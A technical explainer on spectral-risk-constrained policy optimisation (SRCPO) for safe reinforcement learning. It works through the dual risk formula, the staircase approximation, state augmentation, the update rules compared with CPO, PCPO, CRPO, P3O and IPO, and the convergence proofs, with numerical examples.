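Chow and colleagues constrain CVaR itself, but their method may settle at a local optimum. SDAC handles several limits at once, but it replaces CVaR with a mean and a standard deviation. Spectral-risk-constrained policy optimisation (SRCPO), which Kim, Cho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, accepts several limits, each on a spectral risk measure the designer chooses. If there are finitely many states, actions and candidate risk parameters, SRCPO provably converges to the best policy within those limits. As far as its developers know, no earlier method had such a guarantee. The proof depends on splitting the problem into two parts, one dealing only with expectations and the other only with the risk parameters.

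### A formula for every spectral risk measure

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns CVaR into a minimum over one number, β. A more general formula, called the dual form, covers every spectral risk measure whose spectrum is bounded. It takes the minimum over a whole function g. For a random cost Z,

$$R_\sigma(Z)=\min_{g}\Big\{\mathbb{E}[g(Z)]+\int_0^1 g^*\big(\sigma(u)\big)\,du\Big\},\qquad g^*(y)=\sup_x\big(xy-g(x)\big),$$

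where g can be any increasing convex function. It converts the total cost of an episode into a penalty, and each further unit of cost adds at least as much penalty as the one before. The second term depends on g and on the spectrum but not on Z, so for a given g it is a constant.

Pichler (2013) proved the formula for insurance premiums in *Premiums And Reserves, Adjusted By Distortions*. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) then used it for sequential decisions in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, and SRCPO builds on their work.

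The definition of g* implies that g(x) + g*(y) ≥ xy for every x and y. If we set x to the u-quantile of Z and y to the weight σ(u), and average over u from 0 to 1, the left side becomes the expression in braces and the right side becomes the spectral risk. So no choice of g can give a value below the true risk.

The second step finds a g that gives the exact risk. The slope of g at each cost x is the weight that the spectrum σ puts on that cost's rank. For example, if 90% of episodes have a cost below x, the slope at x is σ(0.9).

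For CVaR the spectrum has only two values, 0 and 1/(1−α), so the best g is flat up to the α-quantile and then rises with slope 1/(1−α). Let β be the point where the slope changes. Then $g(x)=(x-\beta)^+/(1-\alpha)$, the constant is β, and the expression in braces is Rockafellar and Uryasev's, $\beta+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(Z-\beta)^+]$.

The SRCPO paper misprints the factor in this expression as 1/α, although it gives g correctly in the same sentence. At α = 0.75, the misprinted expression multiplies cost beyond β by 1.33 instead of 4, so its minimum is the average over the worst three quarters of outcomes instead of the worst quarter.

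Fixing g in the dual form gives the sub-risk measure

$$R^g_\sigma(Z)=\mathbb{E}[g(Z)]+\int_0^1 g^*\big(\sigma(u)\big)\,du .$$

Because it is an expectation plus a constant, its value when a fair coin toss chooses between two policies is the average of its values for each policy, which isn't true of CVaR. McCarthy and colleagues see strong computational benefits in this linear form compared with WCSAC's approximation of CVaR. But g still has to be chosen.

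### Moving the choice of g outside the problem

Kim, Cho and colleagues first rewrite the limits as penalties. Let $\mathcal F(x)$ be 0 if x is zero or negative, and infinite otherwise. A policy that breaks any limit then has a score of minus infinity, and the constrained problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G_R]-\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal F\big(R_{\sigma_i}(G_{C_i})-d_i\big).$$

The true risk is the smallest of the sub-risks, so a policy meets the i-th limit exactly when at least one function $g_i$ brings its sub-risk down to $d_i$. The problem is therefore the same as

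$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G_R]-\sum_{i=1}^N \min_{g_i}\mathcal F\big(R^{g_i}_{\sigma_i}(G_{C_i})-d_i\big).$$

Subtracting the smallest possible penalty is the same as choosing $g_i$ to make the whole score as large as possible. Both the policy and the functions now maximise the same score, and the order of two maximisations never matters. The functions can move to the front:

$$\underbrace{\max_{g_1,\dots,g_N}\ \underbrace{\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G_R]-\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal F\big(R^{g_i}_{\sigma_i}(G_{C_i})-d_i\big)}_{\text{inner problem}}}_{\text{outer problem}} .$$

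The inner problem is the search for a policy with the functions held fixed, and the outer problem is the search for the functions. (The paper writes a supremum in the outer problem. If a best safe policy exists, the functions that fit its own costs attain it.)

This split is exact, which is not guaranteed for a Lagrangian. In a Lagrangian, the policy is chosen to maximise the score and the multipliers to minimise it, and swapping the order of the maximum and minimum can change the answer. The theory of Chow and colleagues' method leaves this possibility open. SRCPO avoids the problem at this stage because both parts of the split maximise the score.

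### Two safe policies that need different values of β

As in Chow and colleagues' method, a wrong β may exclude safe policies but includes no unsafe ones, and every safe policy is included for some β. The set of all safe policies is therefore the union of the sets for each value of β.

Suppose the limit on CVaR at α = 0.75 is 5. Policy X has a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while policy Y always has a cost of 4. Both have a CVaR of 4, so both meet the limit. At β = 4, the sub-risk of X is 4 + 4 × 0.1 × 6 = 6.4. The sub-risk of Y, and of either policy at other values of β, is calculated the same way.

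| β | Sub-risk of X | Sub-risk of Y | Policies admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | X |
| 3 | 5.8 | 7 | Neither |
| 4 | 6.4 | 4 | Y |

X passes for β between about −0.3 and 1.7, and Y passes for β between about 3.7 and 5. No single β admits both.

A fair coin toss between X and Y has a CVaR of 5.2, so two safe policies again combine into an unsafe one. This can't happen for a fixed β, because the average of two sub-risks below 5 is also below 5. The inner problem, which fixes β, therefore avoids this difficulty, but the outer problem still has to choose among sets of policies that may be disconnected from one another.

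Suppose that X and Y are the only policies available and that Y earns more reward. An agent that starts with β = 0 finds X. If it then sets β to the 75% quantile of X, which is 0, β doesn't change and the agent never finds Y. Randomising between the two policies doesn't help, because at β = 0 the agent may choose Y in at most one episode out of twelve, and the 75% quantile of that mixture is still 0.

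Moghimi and Ku's method, QR-SRM, alternates in this way. It maximises a spectral risk measure of the return and has no separate constraints. Each round sets g to the best function for the current policy, using the closed-form solution from the second step of the proof, and then finds the best policy for that g. Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never gets worse from one round to the next, but they don't prove that the process ends at the best policy. They think searching over all the quantiles that define g would take too much computation to be practical.

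The limit of 5 leaves X and Y some slack. With a limit of 4, X would pass only at β = 0 and Y only at β = 4. The best policy often reaches the risk limit, since taking more risk tends to bring more reward, and then the outer problem has to find β precisely. At α = 0.75, a β one unit too high overstates the risk by at most 1, while a β one unit too low can overstate it by 3, so if β has to be rounded, it is safer to round up.

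### From a function to a short list of numbers

For CVaR the outer problem is a search for one number per constraint. For a smooth spectrum, such as the power spectrum 4u³, it is a search over functions, which no computer can carry out directly. Kim, Cho and colleagues therefore replace the spectrum with a staircase of M steps,

$$\tilde\sigma(u)=\eta_1+\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}(\eta_{j+1}-\eta_j)\,\mathbf 1_{u\ge\alpha_j},$$

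where the $\eta_j$ are the heights of the steps and the $\alpha_j$ are the places where the staircase jumps. They choose both to make the area between the staircase and the original spectrum as small as possible, while keeping the total weight at 1.

The best g for a staircase consists of straight pieces. Its slopes are the heights of the steps, which are known in advance. The only unknowns are the costs at which one slope gives way to the next, and there is one of these for each of the M − 1 jumps:

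$$g_\beta(x)=\eta_1x+\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}(\eta_{j+1}-\eta_j)\big(x-\beta[j]\big)^+,\qquad \beta[1]\le\beta[2]\le\dots$$

Each constraint has its own risk parameter β, which is a list of M − 1 numbers. For a given policy, the best β[j] is the $\alpha_j$-quantile of the policy's cost return. CVaR needs only one parameter because its risk spectrum is already a step function with two steps and one jump, so the discretisation introduces no error.

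A staircase is also a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, plus some weight on the ordinary mean if the lowest step is above zero. Working out the constant for $g_\beta$ gives the sub-risk in a more readable form,

$$R^{\beta}_{\tilde\sigma}(Z)=\eta_1\,\mathbb{E}[Z]+\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}w_j\Big(\beta[j]+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\beta[j])^+\big]}{1-\alpha_j}\Big),\qquad w_j=(\eta_{j+1}-\eta_j)(1-\alpha_j).$$

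For example, a rough staircase for 4u³ has heights 0, 1 and 3, with jumps at 0.5 and 0.75. Both weights are 0.5, so the risk is the average of CVaR at α = 0.5 and CVaR at α = 0.75. For policy X, the two CVaRs are 2 and 4, so the staircase risk is 3, compared with an exact risk of 3.4 under 4u³.

Kim, Cho and colleagues prove that the best-fitting staircase changes the risk by at most

$$\frac{C_{\max}\,\sigma(1)}{(1-\gamma)\,M},$$

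where $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step and σ(1) is the weight on the very worst outcome. The proof multiplies the area between the two spectra by the largest cost return that could ever occur, $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Doubling the number of steps halves the bound.

The bound gives little practical assurance, though. The robot's tilt cost is at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 and the spectrum 4u³ the bound is 400/M. With M = 10, it allows an error of 40 on a quantity whose limit was 2.5, and reducing the bound to 1 would require M = 400. Real errors should usually be much smaller, because few policies have costs near the maximum.

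The direction of the error matters more. A wrong β only makes SRCPO too cautious, but a coarse staircase can make it too permissive. The erratic policy, with a cost of 100 in 4% of episodes, has a risk of 15.1 under 4u³ but only 12 under the three-step staircase, so it would wrongly pass a limit of 13. The top step of a staircase typically lies below σ(1), so the approximation tends to underweight the rarest disasters, which might be the reason a designer chose a rising spectrum. To be safe, a designer could subtract the error bound from the threshold, but in the robot's case that would make the threshold negative.

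### The cost of trying every β

With a list of parameters instead of a function, one could lay a grid over their possible values, solve the inner problem at every grid point and keep the policy with the highest return. The only error would come from the grid spacing, but the number of inner problems grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The walking robot has three limits. If each limit applies to a CVaR and the grid has ten values for each β, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 inner problems, and solving each one takes a complete training run. SDAC took 8.4 hours to train on Mini-Cheetah. At that speed, 1,000 runs one after another would take almost a year.

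Smooth spectra produce far more combinations. Approximating one with a five-step staircase takes four parameters. With ten values for each, there are 715 ways to choose the four in increasing order (allowing ties), so three such constraints give about 366 million combinations.

Kim, Cho and colleagues call this search computationally prohibitive. SRCPO instead learns a probability distribution over β while the policies are still training, and gradually shifts it towards values of β that lead to good policies.

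### A state that includes the past

Even for a fixed β, the penalty depends on the total cost of the episode, so the state has to include past costs, as in Chow and colleagues' method. With slopes of 0, 1 and 3, another unit of cost adds 0 to the penalty if the final total stays below β[1], 1 if it lies between β[1] and β[2], and 3 if it is above β[2].

SRCPO adds to the state a running total $e_i$ for each cost, and the discount factor accumulated so far, b:

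$$\bar s_t=(s_t,e_{1,t},\dots,e_{N,t},b_t),\qquad e_{i,t+1}=\frac{e_{i,t}+c_{i,t}}{\gamma},\qquad b_{t+1}=\gamma\, b_t .$$

The totals start at 0 and b starts at 1. Dividing the totals by γ at every step keeps past costs discounted on the same scale as future ones, as it does for Chow and colleagues' budget. The whole episode's cost return is then b times the sum of $e_i$ and the cost return from the current step onward.

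Suppose γ = 0.5, which is unrealistically low but keeps the numbers simple, and the first two steps have costs of 4 and 2. The running total is 8 after the first step and 20 after the second, when b is 0.25. Multiplying 20 by b gives 5, the discounted cost so far (4 + 0.5 × 2). If the cost return from here on is 8, the whole episode has a cost return of 0.25 × (20 + 8) = 7.

This larger state contains everything about the past that affects the probability of any final total, which restores the Markov property. The penalty is now applied once, at the end of the episode, and depends only on the final state, so the inner problem is an ordinary CMDP with limits on averages. The robot with three limits needs four extra numbers in its state.

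For CVaR alone, one number per cost would be enough. Bäuerle and Glauner explain that scaling both the total and β by the same factor scales the penalty $(x-\beta)^+$ by that factor too, so discounting doesn't have to be tracked separately. This is why Chow and colleagues needed only one budget. Several jumps would each need their own budget, so storing the total and b is more compact.

Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy that uses only the current state and running total can match one that uses the full history. Their proof covers one return, episodes of fixed length and any objective that is a weighted average of quantiles. They take an arbitrary full-history policy and average its action probabilities over histories that share the same current state and running total. The averaged policy has the same objective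 value. The same kind of averaging works for several costs if the histories share the current state and every running total, because the new policy then reaches each combination of state and totals with the same probability as the old one.

SRCPO's convergence proof assumes finitely many augmented states, but the running totals are continuous. Bastani and colleagues handle this in their own setting by rounding every reward up to a multiple of a small number, and they prove that the resulting loss can be made as small as desired. With hard limits, rounding could also make a policy that just meets a limit violate it, so the same approach would need some margin.

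In the robot experiments, Kim, Cho and colleagues gave SRCPO's policy and critic networks only the ordinary state, not the larger one, to make the comparison with methods that don't track past costs fair. They did the same for CVaR-CPO, which normally keeps a budget in its state. A policy trained this way can't respond to a stumble earlier in the episode by walking more carefully, and the theory for the inner problem doesn't strictly apply to it.

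### What Bäuerle and Glauner had solved

Bäuerle and Glauner had already divided a problem into an inner search for a policy and an outer search for g. Their problem was simpler because they only minimised the spectral risk of one total cost, with no reward to maximise and no limits to respect. Their main application is an insurer that decides each year how much of its risk to pass on to a reinsurer. If the reinsurer charges in proportion to the expected claims it takes over, then under the best contract the reinsurer pays everything above a fixed amount.

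The inner problem has been solved completely, at least in theory. When the state includes the accumulated cost and the discount factor, the problem has a Bellman equation, and an optimal policy exists under fairly mild conditions. This holds for finite and infinite time horizons and for continuous states and actions.

For the outer problem, Bäuerle and Glauner proved that a best g exists. They approximate g with straight pieces that meet at m evenly spaced costs, and show that the error is at most 2σ(1)/(m − 1) times the largest possible total cost. They then suggest a general-purpose global search, such as simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to escape from a local optimum. Moghimi and Ku also describe the work this way. Kim, Cho and colleagues are too harsh when they write that Bäuerle and Glauner provided no method for finding the best g.

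Bäuerle and Glauner fix the costs at which the slope of g may change and search for the slopes, whereas SRCPO fixes the slopes and searches for the costs. SRCPO needs far fewer parameters when the spectrum has few jumps. For example, if the largest possible total cost is 100 and σ(1) = 4, Bäuerle and Glauner's bound requires 801 points to guarantee an error of at most 1. Under a CVaR limit with the same σ(1), SRCPO has a single parameter and no approximation error.

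Their version keeps the original spectrum and only restricts the choice of g. Every g either overstates the risk or gives its exact value, so a coarse grid can make the estimate too high but never too low. That would be an advantage for safety over SRCPO's staircase, which can underestimate the risk.

Bäuerle and Glauner left open how to search for g efficiently, since the outer problem isn't convex and each new g requires solving the inner problem again. They also didn't consider constraints. Their inner method computes the value of every state and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. This method is hard to extend to a problem where the agent must maximise one quantity while keeping several others within limits. SRCPO instead uses a policy gradient for the inner problem.

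## Solving the inner problem with policy updates

When β is fixed, each limit in SRCPO's inner problem applies to a sub-risk, which is a constant plus the expected penalty on an episode's total cost. Kim, Cho and colleagues use a policy gradient to search for the best policy within these limits. This requires a measure of how much a single action changes the sub-risk, and a rule for combining the reward gradient with those of several limits.

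### How one action changes the sub-risk

In SRCPO's enlarged state $\bar s$, which records the running total $e_i$ of each cost and the accumulated discount factor b, the final cost return is $b(e_i+Y)$. Here Y is the random cost return from this point onward. The risk value function is the expected final penalty, given everything that has happened so far:

$$V_i^\pi(\bar s)=\mathbb{E}\big[g_i\big(b\,(e_i+Y)\big)\big].$$

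$Q_i^\pi(\bar s,a)$ is the same expectation when the next action is also fixed, and the risk advantage is

$$A_i^\pi(\bar s,a)=\frac{Q_i^\pi(\bar s,a)-V_i^\pi(\bar s)}{b}.$$

The robot that has stumbled has incurred a cost of 20 and can now walk carefully at a further cost of 1 or fast at a further cost of 5. Ignoring discounting, with β = 20 and α = 0.75, every unit of cost above 20 adds 4 to the penalty, so the penalty is 4 for careful walking and 20 for fast walking. If the policy chooses each with equal probability, the risk value is 12, and the risk advantages are −8 for careful walking and 8 for fast walking. For a robot in the same pose that hasn't stumbled, both advantages are zero.

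The recursion for these values is simpler than the ordinary Bellman equation. $Q_i^\pi(\bar s,a)$ is the expected risk value of the next state, with no cost added and no discount, because the next state's running total already includes the cost of the step.

Late actions have little effect on a discounted total. With γ = 0.99, b is 0.13 after 200 steps, and the gap between Q and V shrinks in proportion. Dividing by b puts early and late actions on the same scale.

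SRCPO calculates the risk values from its distributional critic, without training a separate network for them. The critic predicts 25 quantiles of the cost still to come. The algorithm adds the running total to each quantile, multiplies the sum by b, applies the penalty function and averages the results. If a critic with only four quantiles predicted 1, 1, 3 and 5 after the stumble, the penalties would be 4, 4, 12 and 20, and the risk value would be 10.

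### The difference between two policies

Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the i-th sub-risk of policy π at the fixed β. Theorem 5.2 of the SRCPO paper gives the exact change in sub-risk from a policy π to any other policy π′:

$$J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar s\sim\rho^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_i^{\pi}(\bar s,a)\big].$$

This has the same form as the performance-difference identity behind CPO and is proved by the same kind of cancellation. The right-hand side is a sum over the steps of an episode of π′, with step t weighted by $\gamma^t$. This weight equals b, so it cancels the division by b and leaves the sum of the differences Q − V. Since Q is the expected value of the next state, neighbouring terms cancel and only the two ends of the episode remain. The term at the start is the expected penalty of π, with a minus sign. Towards the end, discounting makes the remaining cost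 almost zero, so the value approaches the penalty on the cost that π′ has actually incurred. The constants in the two sub-risks are equal and cancel.

Suppose the old policy tosses its coin after a stumble and the new one always walks carefully. The robot stumbles in a quarter of its episodes, and careful walking has a risk advantage of −8, so the sub-risk falls by 8/4 = 2. Calculating the sub-risk directly gives the same result, a fall from 20 + 12/4 = 23 to 20 + 4/4 = 21.

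No such identity holds for CVaR itself, because the best β changes with the policy and the constants then differ.

The risk advantage in the theorem is the ordinary cost advantage for a modified cost, which at each step is the increase in the penalty so far, divided by b. The discounted sum of these modified costs is the final penalty, up to a constant. For CVaR at α = 0.75, the modified cost is zero until the discounted total of the original costs passes β, and four times the step's original cost after that. So any method for limits on average costs, including CPO, can in principle work on the inner problem.

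The policy gradient follows at once. Risk advantages average to zero under the policy they belong to, so for a small change in the policy the shift in visited states has no first-order effect:

$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_i^{\pi}(\bar s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid\bar s)\big].$$

### One update for safe policies, another for unsafe ones

SRCPO now has a gradient for the reward and one for each sub-risk. It combines them differently depending on whether the current policy meets its limits. With a step size $h_k$ at update k (the paper writes ζ) and the pseudo-inverse $F^\dagger$ of the Fisher matrix, the rule is

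$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+h_k F^\dagger\,\nabla\Big(J_R-h_k\sum_i\lambda_i J_i\Big)\quad\text{if every limit holds,}$$

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+h_k F^\dagger\,\nabla\Big(h_k\,\nu\,J_R-\sum_i\lambda_i J_i\Big)\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

A safe policy follows the reward gradient, with a small correction for the limits. An unsafe policy follows a weighted mixture of the gradients of the broken limits, with a small correction for the reward. The weights $\lambda_i$ and ν may change at every update, but they must lie between 0 and a fixed cap $\lambda_{\max}$. For an unsafe policy, the weights on the broken limits sum to 1 and the others are zero.

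The convergence argument relies mainly on the extra factor $h_k$ on the corrections. The step sizes must satisfy the Robbins–Monro condition, so their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. With $h_k=1/k$, for example, the squares add up to about 1.64. The main terms can therefore move the policy any distance, while the total effect of the corrections over training is limited. A poor choice of correction can slow the algorithm down but can't prevent it from converging to the optimum.

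### Are the weights Lagrange multipliers?

Both directions look like natural-gradient steps on a Lagrangian, since each is a weighted sum of reward and cost gradients. In a Lagrangian method, however, the multipliers have to approach particular values. For example, if there is one limit and the reward gradient is three times the cost gradient at the best safe policy, the method has to learn λ = 3 for the two to balance.

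In SRCPO, the cost gradient's weight can't settle at 3 because, while the policy is within its limit, the effective weight is $h_k\lambda$, which shrinks to zero. The policy keeps crossing the limit and coming back. In this simplified picture, a reward update moves the policy three times as far as a repair update moves it back, so there are three repairs for every reward update, and the frequency of repairs replaces the multiplier.

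This makes the method only partly Lagrangian. Some versions compute multipliers, but only for the small problem of a single update, and SRCPO then caps or rescales them. The method doesn't need multipliers that converge to those of the full problem. However, a policy near the boundary may slightly exceed the limit after most updates, though the violations should shrink as the steps get smaller.

### Four more methods for choosing the weights

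Kim, Cho and colleagues left the weights unspecified so that their rule would include earlier methods as special cases. Besides CPO and SDAC, they consider four other methods, all designed for limits on average costs.

In *CRPO*, Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) proposed the simplest of these, constraint-rectified policy optimisation. If every cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, CRPO takes a step that raises the reward. Otherwise it picks any one of the costs that are too high and takes a step to lower only that cost. CRPO has no multipliers to learn, so it returns to raising the reward as soon as every cost is back within tolerance, whereas a learned multiplier may take many updates to come down. In tests on two small control tasks with two limits each, CRPO's costs followed the limits closely. A Lagrangian method with a tuned step size ended up safe but tended to enforce the limits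 too much or too little. Both methods used neural networks and the same trust-region optimiser, with ten runs each.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO, which first takes the best step for the reward and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit. In the two-parameter example used for CPO, the reward gradient is (10, 10), the cost gradient is (10, 0) and a step can be 0.1 long. When the cost is exactly at its limit, the reward step is (0.071, 0.071), and the projection reduces it to (0, 0.071). CPO takes the full step of (0, 0.1) and gains about 40% more reward. When the cost is 1.2 too high, PCPO's step is (−0.12, 0.071). By the linear estimate, this step brings the cost fully back to the limit, which CPO's recovery step doesn't, but it is longer than the trust region allows. The worst-case bound that Yang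 and colleagues prove therefore gets weaker as the initial violation grows. On four tasks, two with simulated robots and two in traffic management, PCPO had about 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and 15% more reward.

P3O, or penalised proximal policy optimisation, subtracts a penalty for every limit that the new policy is predicted to break. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each predicted excess by the same factor p:

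$$\text{estimated reward}-p\sum_i\max\big(0,\ \text{predicted excess of cost } i\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that this penalised update has exactly the same solutions as the constrained update if p is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. When the cost in the two-parameter example is 0.6 too high, CPO's multiplier is 1.75. With the same trust region, any p above 1.75 brings the estimated cost back to the limit, while p = 1.5 leaves it 0.15 too high. The multiplier is unknown in advance, and choosing a huge p to be sure of exceeding it increases the error from using the old policy's states, which grows in proportion to p. They either raise p gradually up to a cap or rescale the advantages so that one fixed value works across tasks. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses an exact penalty, but lets each update use only a fixed fraction of the remaining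 slack.

Interior-point policy optimisation (*IPO*; Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) keeps the policy inside the safe region by adding the logarithm of each limit's slack, divided by a setting t, to the objective. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the slack runs out. Its gradient gives the cost a weight of 1/(t × slack), so with t = 20 the weight is 0.05 at a slack of 1, 0.5 at 0.1 and 5 at 0.01. A larger t comes closer to a hard limit but, as Belouadah and colleagues point out, makes the gradients near the boundary steeper. With m limits, Liu and colleagues bound the loss of reward by m/t, or 0.15 for three limits at t = 20. Their proof assumes that a point where the gradient vanishes is an optimum, which is true for convex problems but not for neural networks. The method must also start from a safe policy, because the logarithm of a negative slack is undefined.

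### The weights side by side

The table gives the weights that Kim, Cho and colleagues assign to each method. The weights in the second column are relative to a reward weight of 1, and SRCPO's rule caps them at $h_k\lambda_{\max}$. The reward weight in the last column is relative to the costs and has the same cap.

| Method | Weight on each limit while all hold | Weights on broken limits | Reward weight during repair |
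|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Multiplier from its small problem | 1, with a single limit only | 0 |
| PCPO | 0 | 1, with a single limit only | 0 |
| CRPO | 0 | 1 on one broken limit, 0 on the rest | 0 |
| P3O | 0 | Equal | 1/(p × number of broken limits) |
| IPO | 1/(t × slack) | Not covered | Not covered |
| SDAC | Multiplier from the same small problem as CPO | Multipliers from its quadratic programme, scaled to sum to 1 | 0 |
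| SRCPO | Ratio of multipliers from a quadratic programme | As in SDAC | 0 |

Kim, Cho and colleagues leave CPO, PCPO and IPO out of the case where several limits are broken because, they say, these methods didn't handle it. That is fair for CPO, whose recovery formula contains one cost gradient, and for IPO, but a little too strong for PCPO, since Yang and colleagues suggest projecting onto the limits in turn.

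Some entries are also simplified. PCPO's actual weight on a limit is positive whenever the reward step would cross that limit, even if the current policy is safe. P3O's penalty can likewise take effect partway through an update. When its limit is broken, CPO ignores the reward only if a single update cannot bring the policy back within the limit.

### SRCPO's own choice

When constraints are violated, SRCPO uses the quadratic programme from SDAC, because Kim, Lee and Oh had found that correcting several violations at once worked better on the Cassie robot than correcting them one after another.

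For safe policies, Kim, Cho and colleagues expected more stable behaviour from methods that consider the reward and the limits together. They offer this as a hypothesis. CPO and SDAC do so, but with several limits their small problem has an awkward nonlinear dual. IPO's weights can cause numerical errors close to a limit. SRCPO avoids both by turning the reward into a constraint as well. It looks for the smallest parameter change x that solves

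$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\,x^\top F x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla J_R^\top x\ge r,\qquad J_i+\nabla J_i^\top x\le d_i\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where r is the largest estimated gain in reward that any step inside the trust region could achieve. This is a quadratic programme, for which fast and reliable solvers exist.

In the two-parameter example, r is 1.41. When the cost is at its limit, the first parameter cannot increase, so the whole gain must come from the second and the solution is (0, 0.141). This step is too long for the trust region, and shortening it to fit gives (0, 0.1), the same step as CPO. When the cost is 0.6 below its limit, the shortened step is (0.059, 0.081), compared with (0.06, 0.08) for CPO. In this example, the new problem therefore gives nearly the same steps as CPO with simpler computation.

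However, the reward requirement is impossible to meet if the reward and a cost rise in exactly the same direction and the cost is at its limit, because no step raises one without the other. CPO would leave the policy where it is, but SRCPO's quadratic programme has no solution, so an implementation needs a fallback. This can easily happen, because with one active limit the two gradients line up in this way at the best safe policy. The convergence theory doesn't depend on the fallback, since it allows any weights up to the cap.

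SRCPO sets the step size by dividing the trust-region size by the length of the update direction, measured with the Fisher matrix. It clips this length to a fixed range so that the step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro condition when the trust region shrinks at a suitable rate.

### Three repair rules on one example

Suppose a policy has two parameters, F is the identity matrix, and the gradients of the two sub-risks are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first sub-risk exceeds its limit by 1 and the second by 2.

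The smallest step that satisfies both limits is (−1, −2). In SRCPO's version of SDAC's programme, the multipliers are 1 and 2, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. P3O gives each limit a weight of 1/2, and CRPO puts all the weight on one limit.

If every update moves the parameters by 0.1 and the gradients stay the same, the SDAC rule moves straight to the point where both limits hold and needs 23 updates. P3O, ignoring its small reward term, meets the first limit on the way to the second and needs 25 in total. CRPO needs 30, whatever order it picks the limits in. The differences are small because correcting one violation doesn't interfere with correcting the other.

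The originally published version of SDAC would initially behave like P3O here. With a small trust region, its cap cuts both required reductions to the same size, so their weights are equal.

The rules differ more when the costs have different units. If the second cost is measured in units a hundred times smaller, its gradient becomes (0, 100) and its excess becomes 200. The SDAC rule still moves in the direction (−1, −2), because its second multiplier shrinks to compensate. P3O's equal weights give (−0.5, −50), so the update barely reduces the first cost relative to the second until the second meets its limit. Rescaling the advantages, as Zhang and colleagues do in practice, should remove much of this effect.

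### Why the policy converges

Theorem 5.3 of the SRCPO paper shows that the two-case rule converges to an optimal policy of the inner problem. The theorem assumes finitely many actions and enlarged states, exact gradients, step sizes that meet the Robbins–Monro condition, and at least one policy that meets every limit with some margin. It also assumes a softmax policy with a separate parameter $\theta(\bar s,a)$ for every action in every enlarged state, so that the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\theta(\bar s,a)}$.

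For such a policy, a natural-gradient step adds a multiple of each action's advantage to that action's parameter. For example, if two actions each have probability 50% and their advantages are 1 and −1, adding 0.1 times each advantage raises the better action's probability to 55%.

The proof follows the distance between the current policy $\pi_k$ and some fixed comparison policy $\hat\pi$. Let $D_k$ be the KL divergence between them, averaged over the states that $\hat\pi$ visits. The performance-difference identities lead to

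$$h_k\big(J_R(\hat\pi)-J_R(\pi_k)\big)\le D_k-D_{k+1}+c\,h_k^2\quad\text{for a reward update,}$$

$$h_k\sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_i(\pi_k)-J_i(\hat\pi)\big)\le D_k-D_{k+1}+c\,h_k^2\quad\text{for a repair,}$$

where the constant c also absorbs the small correction terms. In words, whenever the comparison policy is better at what the update is trying to improve, the update brings the current policy closer to it, apart from an error of order $h_k^2$. Theorem 5.2 is what makes the second line possible, since it gives sub-risks the same identity as the reward.

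Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy that meets every limit with a margin. Each repair reduces the distance to $\hat\pi$ by at least $h_k$ times the margin, minus the small error. The distance can't fall below zero and the errors have a finite sum, so the algorithm can't keep making almost only repairs. The step sizes of the updates at which all limits hold must therefore add up to infinity.

Now let $\hat\pi$ be the best safe policy $\pi^*$. The left side of the repair inequality is positive, because $\pi^*$ meets limits that the current policy breaks, so repairs don't spoil the count. Adding up all the updates gives

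$$\sum_{k:\ \text{all limits hold}}h_k\big(J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\pi_k)\big)<\infty .$$

None of these terms is negative, since no safe policy has a higher reward than $\pi^*$. The step sizes in the sum add up to infinity, so the gap in reward can't stay above any fixed positive amount.

Kim, Cho and colleagues conclude that the gap tends to zero, but a finite sum also allows occasional large gaps, as long as they become rare enough. The argument still shows that training keeps returning to safe policies arbitrarily close to the optimum, so storing the best safe policy found so far would be enough. The theorem covers only policies that meet every limit, and the last policy may be unsafe if training stops in the middle of a repair. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a stronger kind of guarantee, that the last policy itself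 approaches the optimum, for a method with learned multipliers and a regularised Lagrangian.

### How fast it converges

For a convergence rate, Kim, Cho and colleagues change the rule slightly, following Xu and colleagues. They fix the number of updates T in advance, keep the step size constant at $(1-\gamma)^{2.5}/\sqrt T$, and count a limit as met if the sub-risk exceeds it by no more than a small tolerance. Theorem A.3 then bounds the average loss of reward, over the policies that count as safe, by

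$$\frac{2D+20K^2}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\sqrt T} .$$

The tolerance is the same number, so these policies may also break their limits by that much. D is the initial distance to the optimal policy. K is at least 1 and grows with the number of limits, the cap on the weights, and the largest possible reward and cost of a step.

Halving the bound takes four times as many updates, which is normal for methods of this type. The main problem is the constants. At γ = 0.99, $(1-\gamma)^{2.5}$ is 0.00001, so even with D = 0 and K = 1 the bound is 2,000,000/√T. It falls below 1 only after 4 × 10¹² updates, which would take about 127,000 years at one update per second. After a million updates the bound is still 2,000, far above 100, the largest possible return when rewards are at most 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the bound would fall below 1 after 40 million updates.

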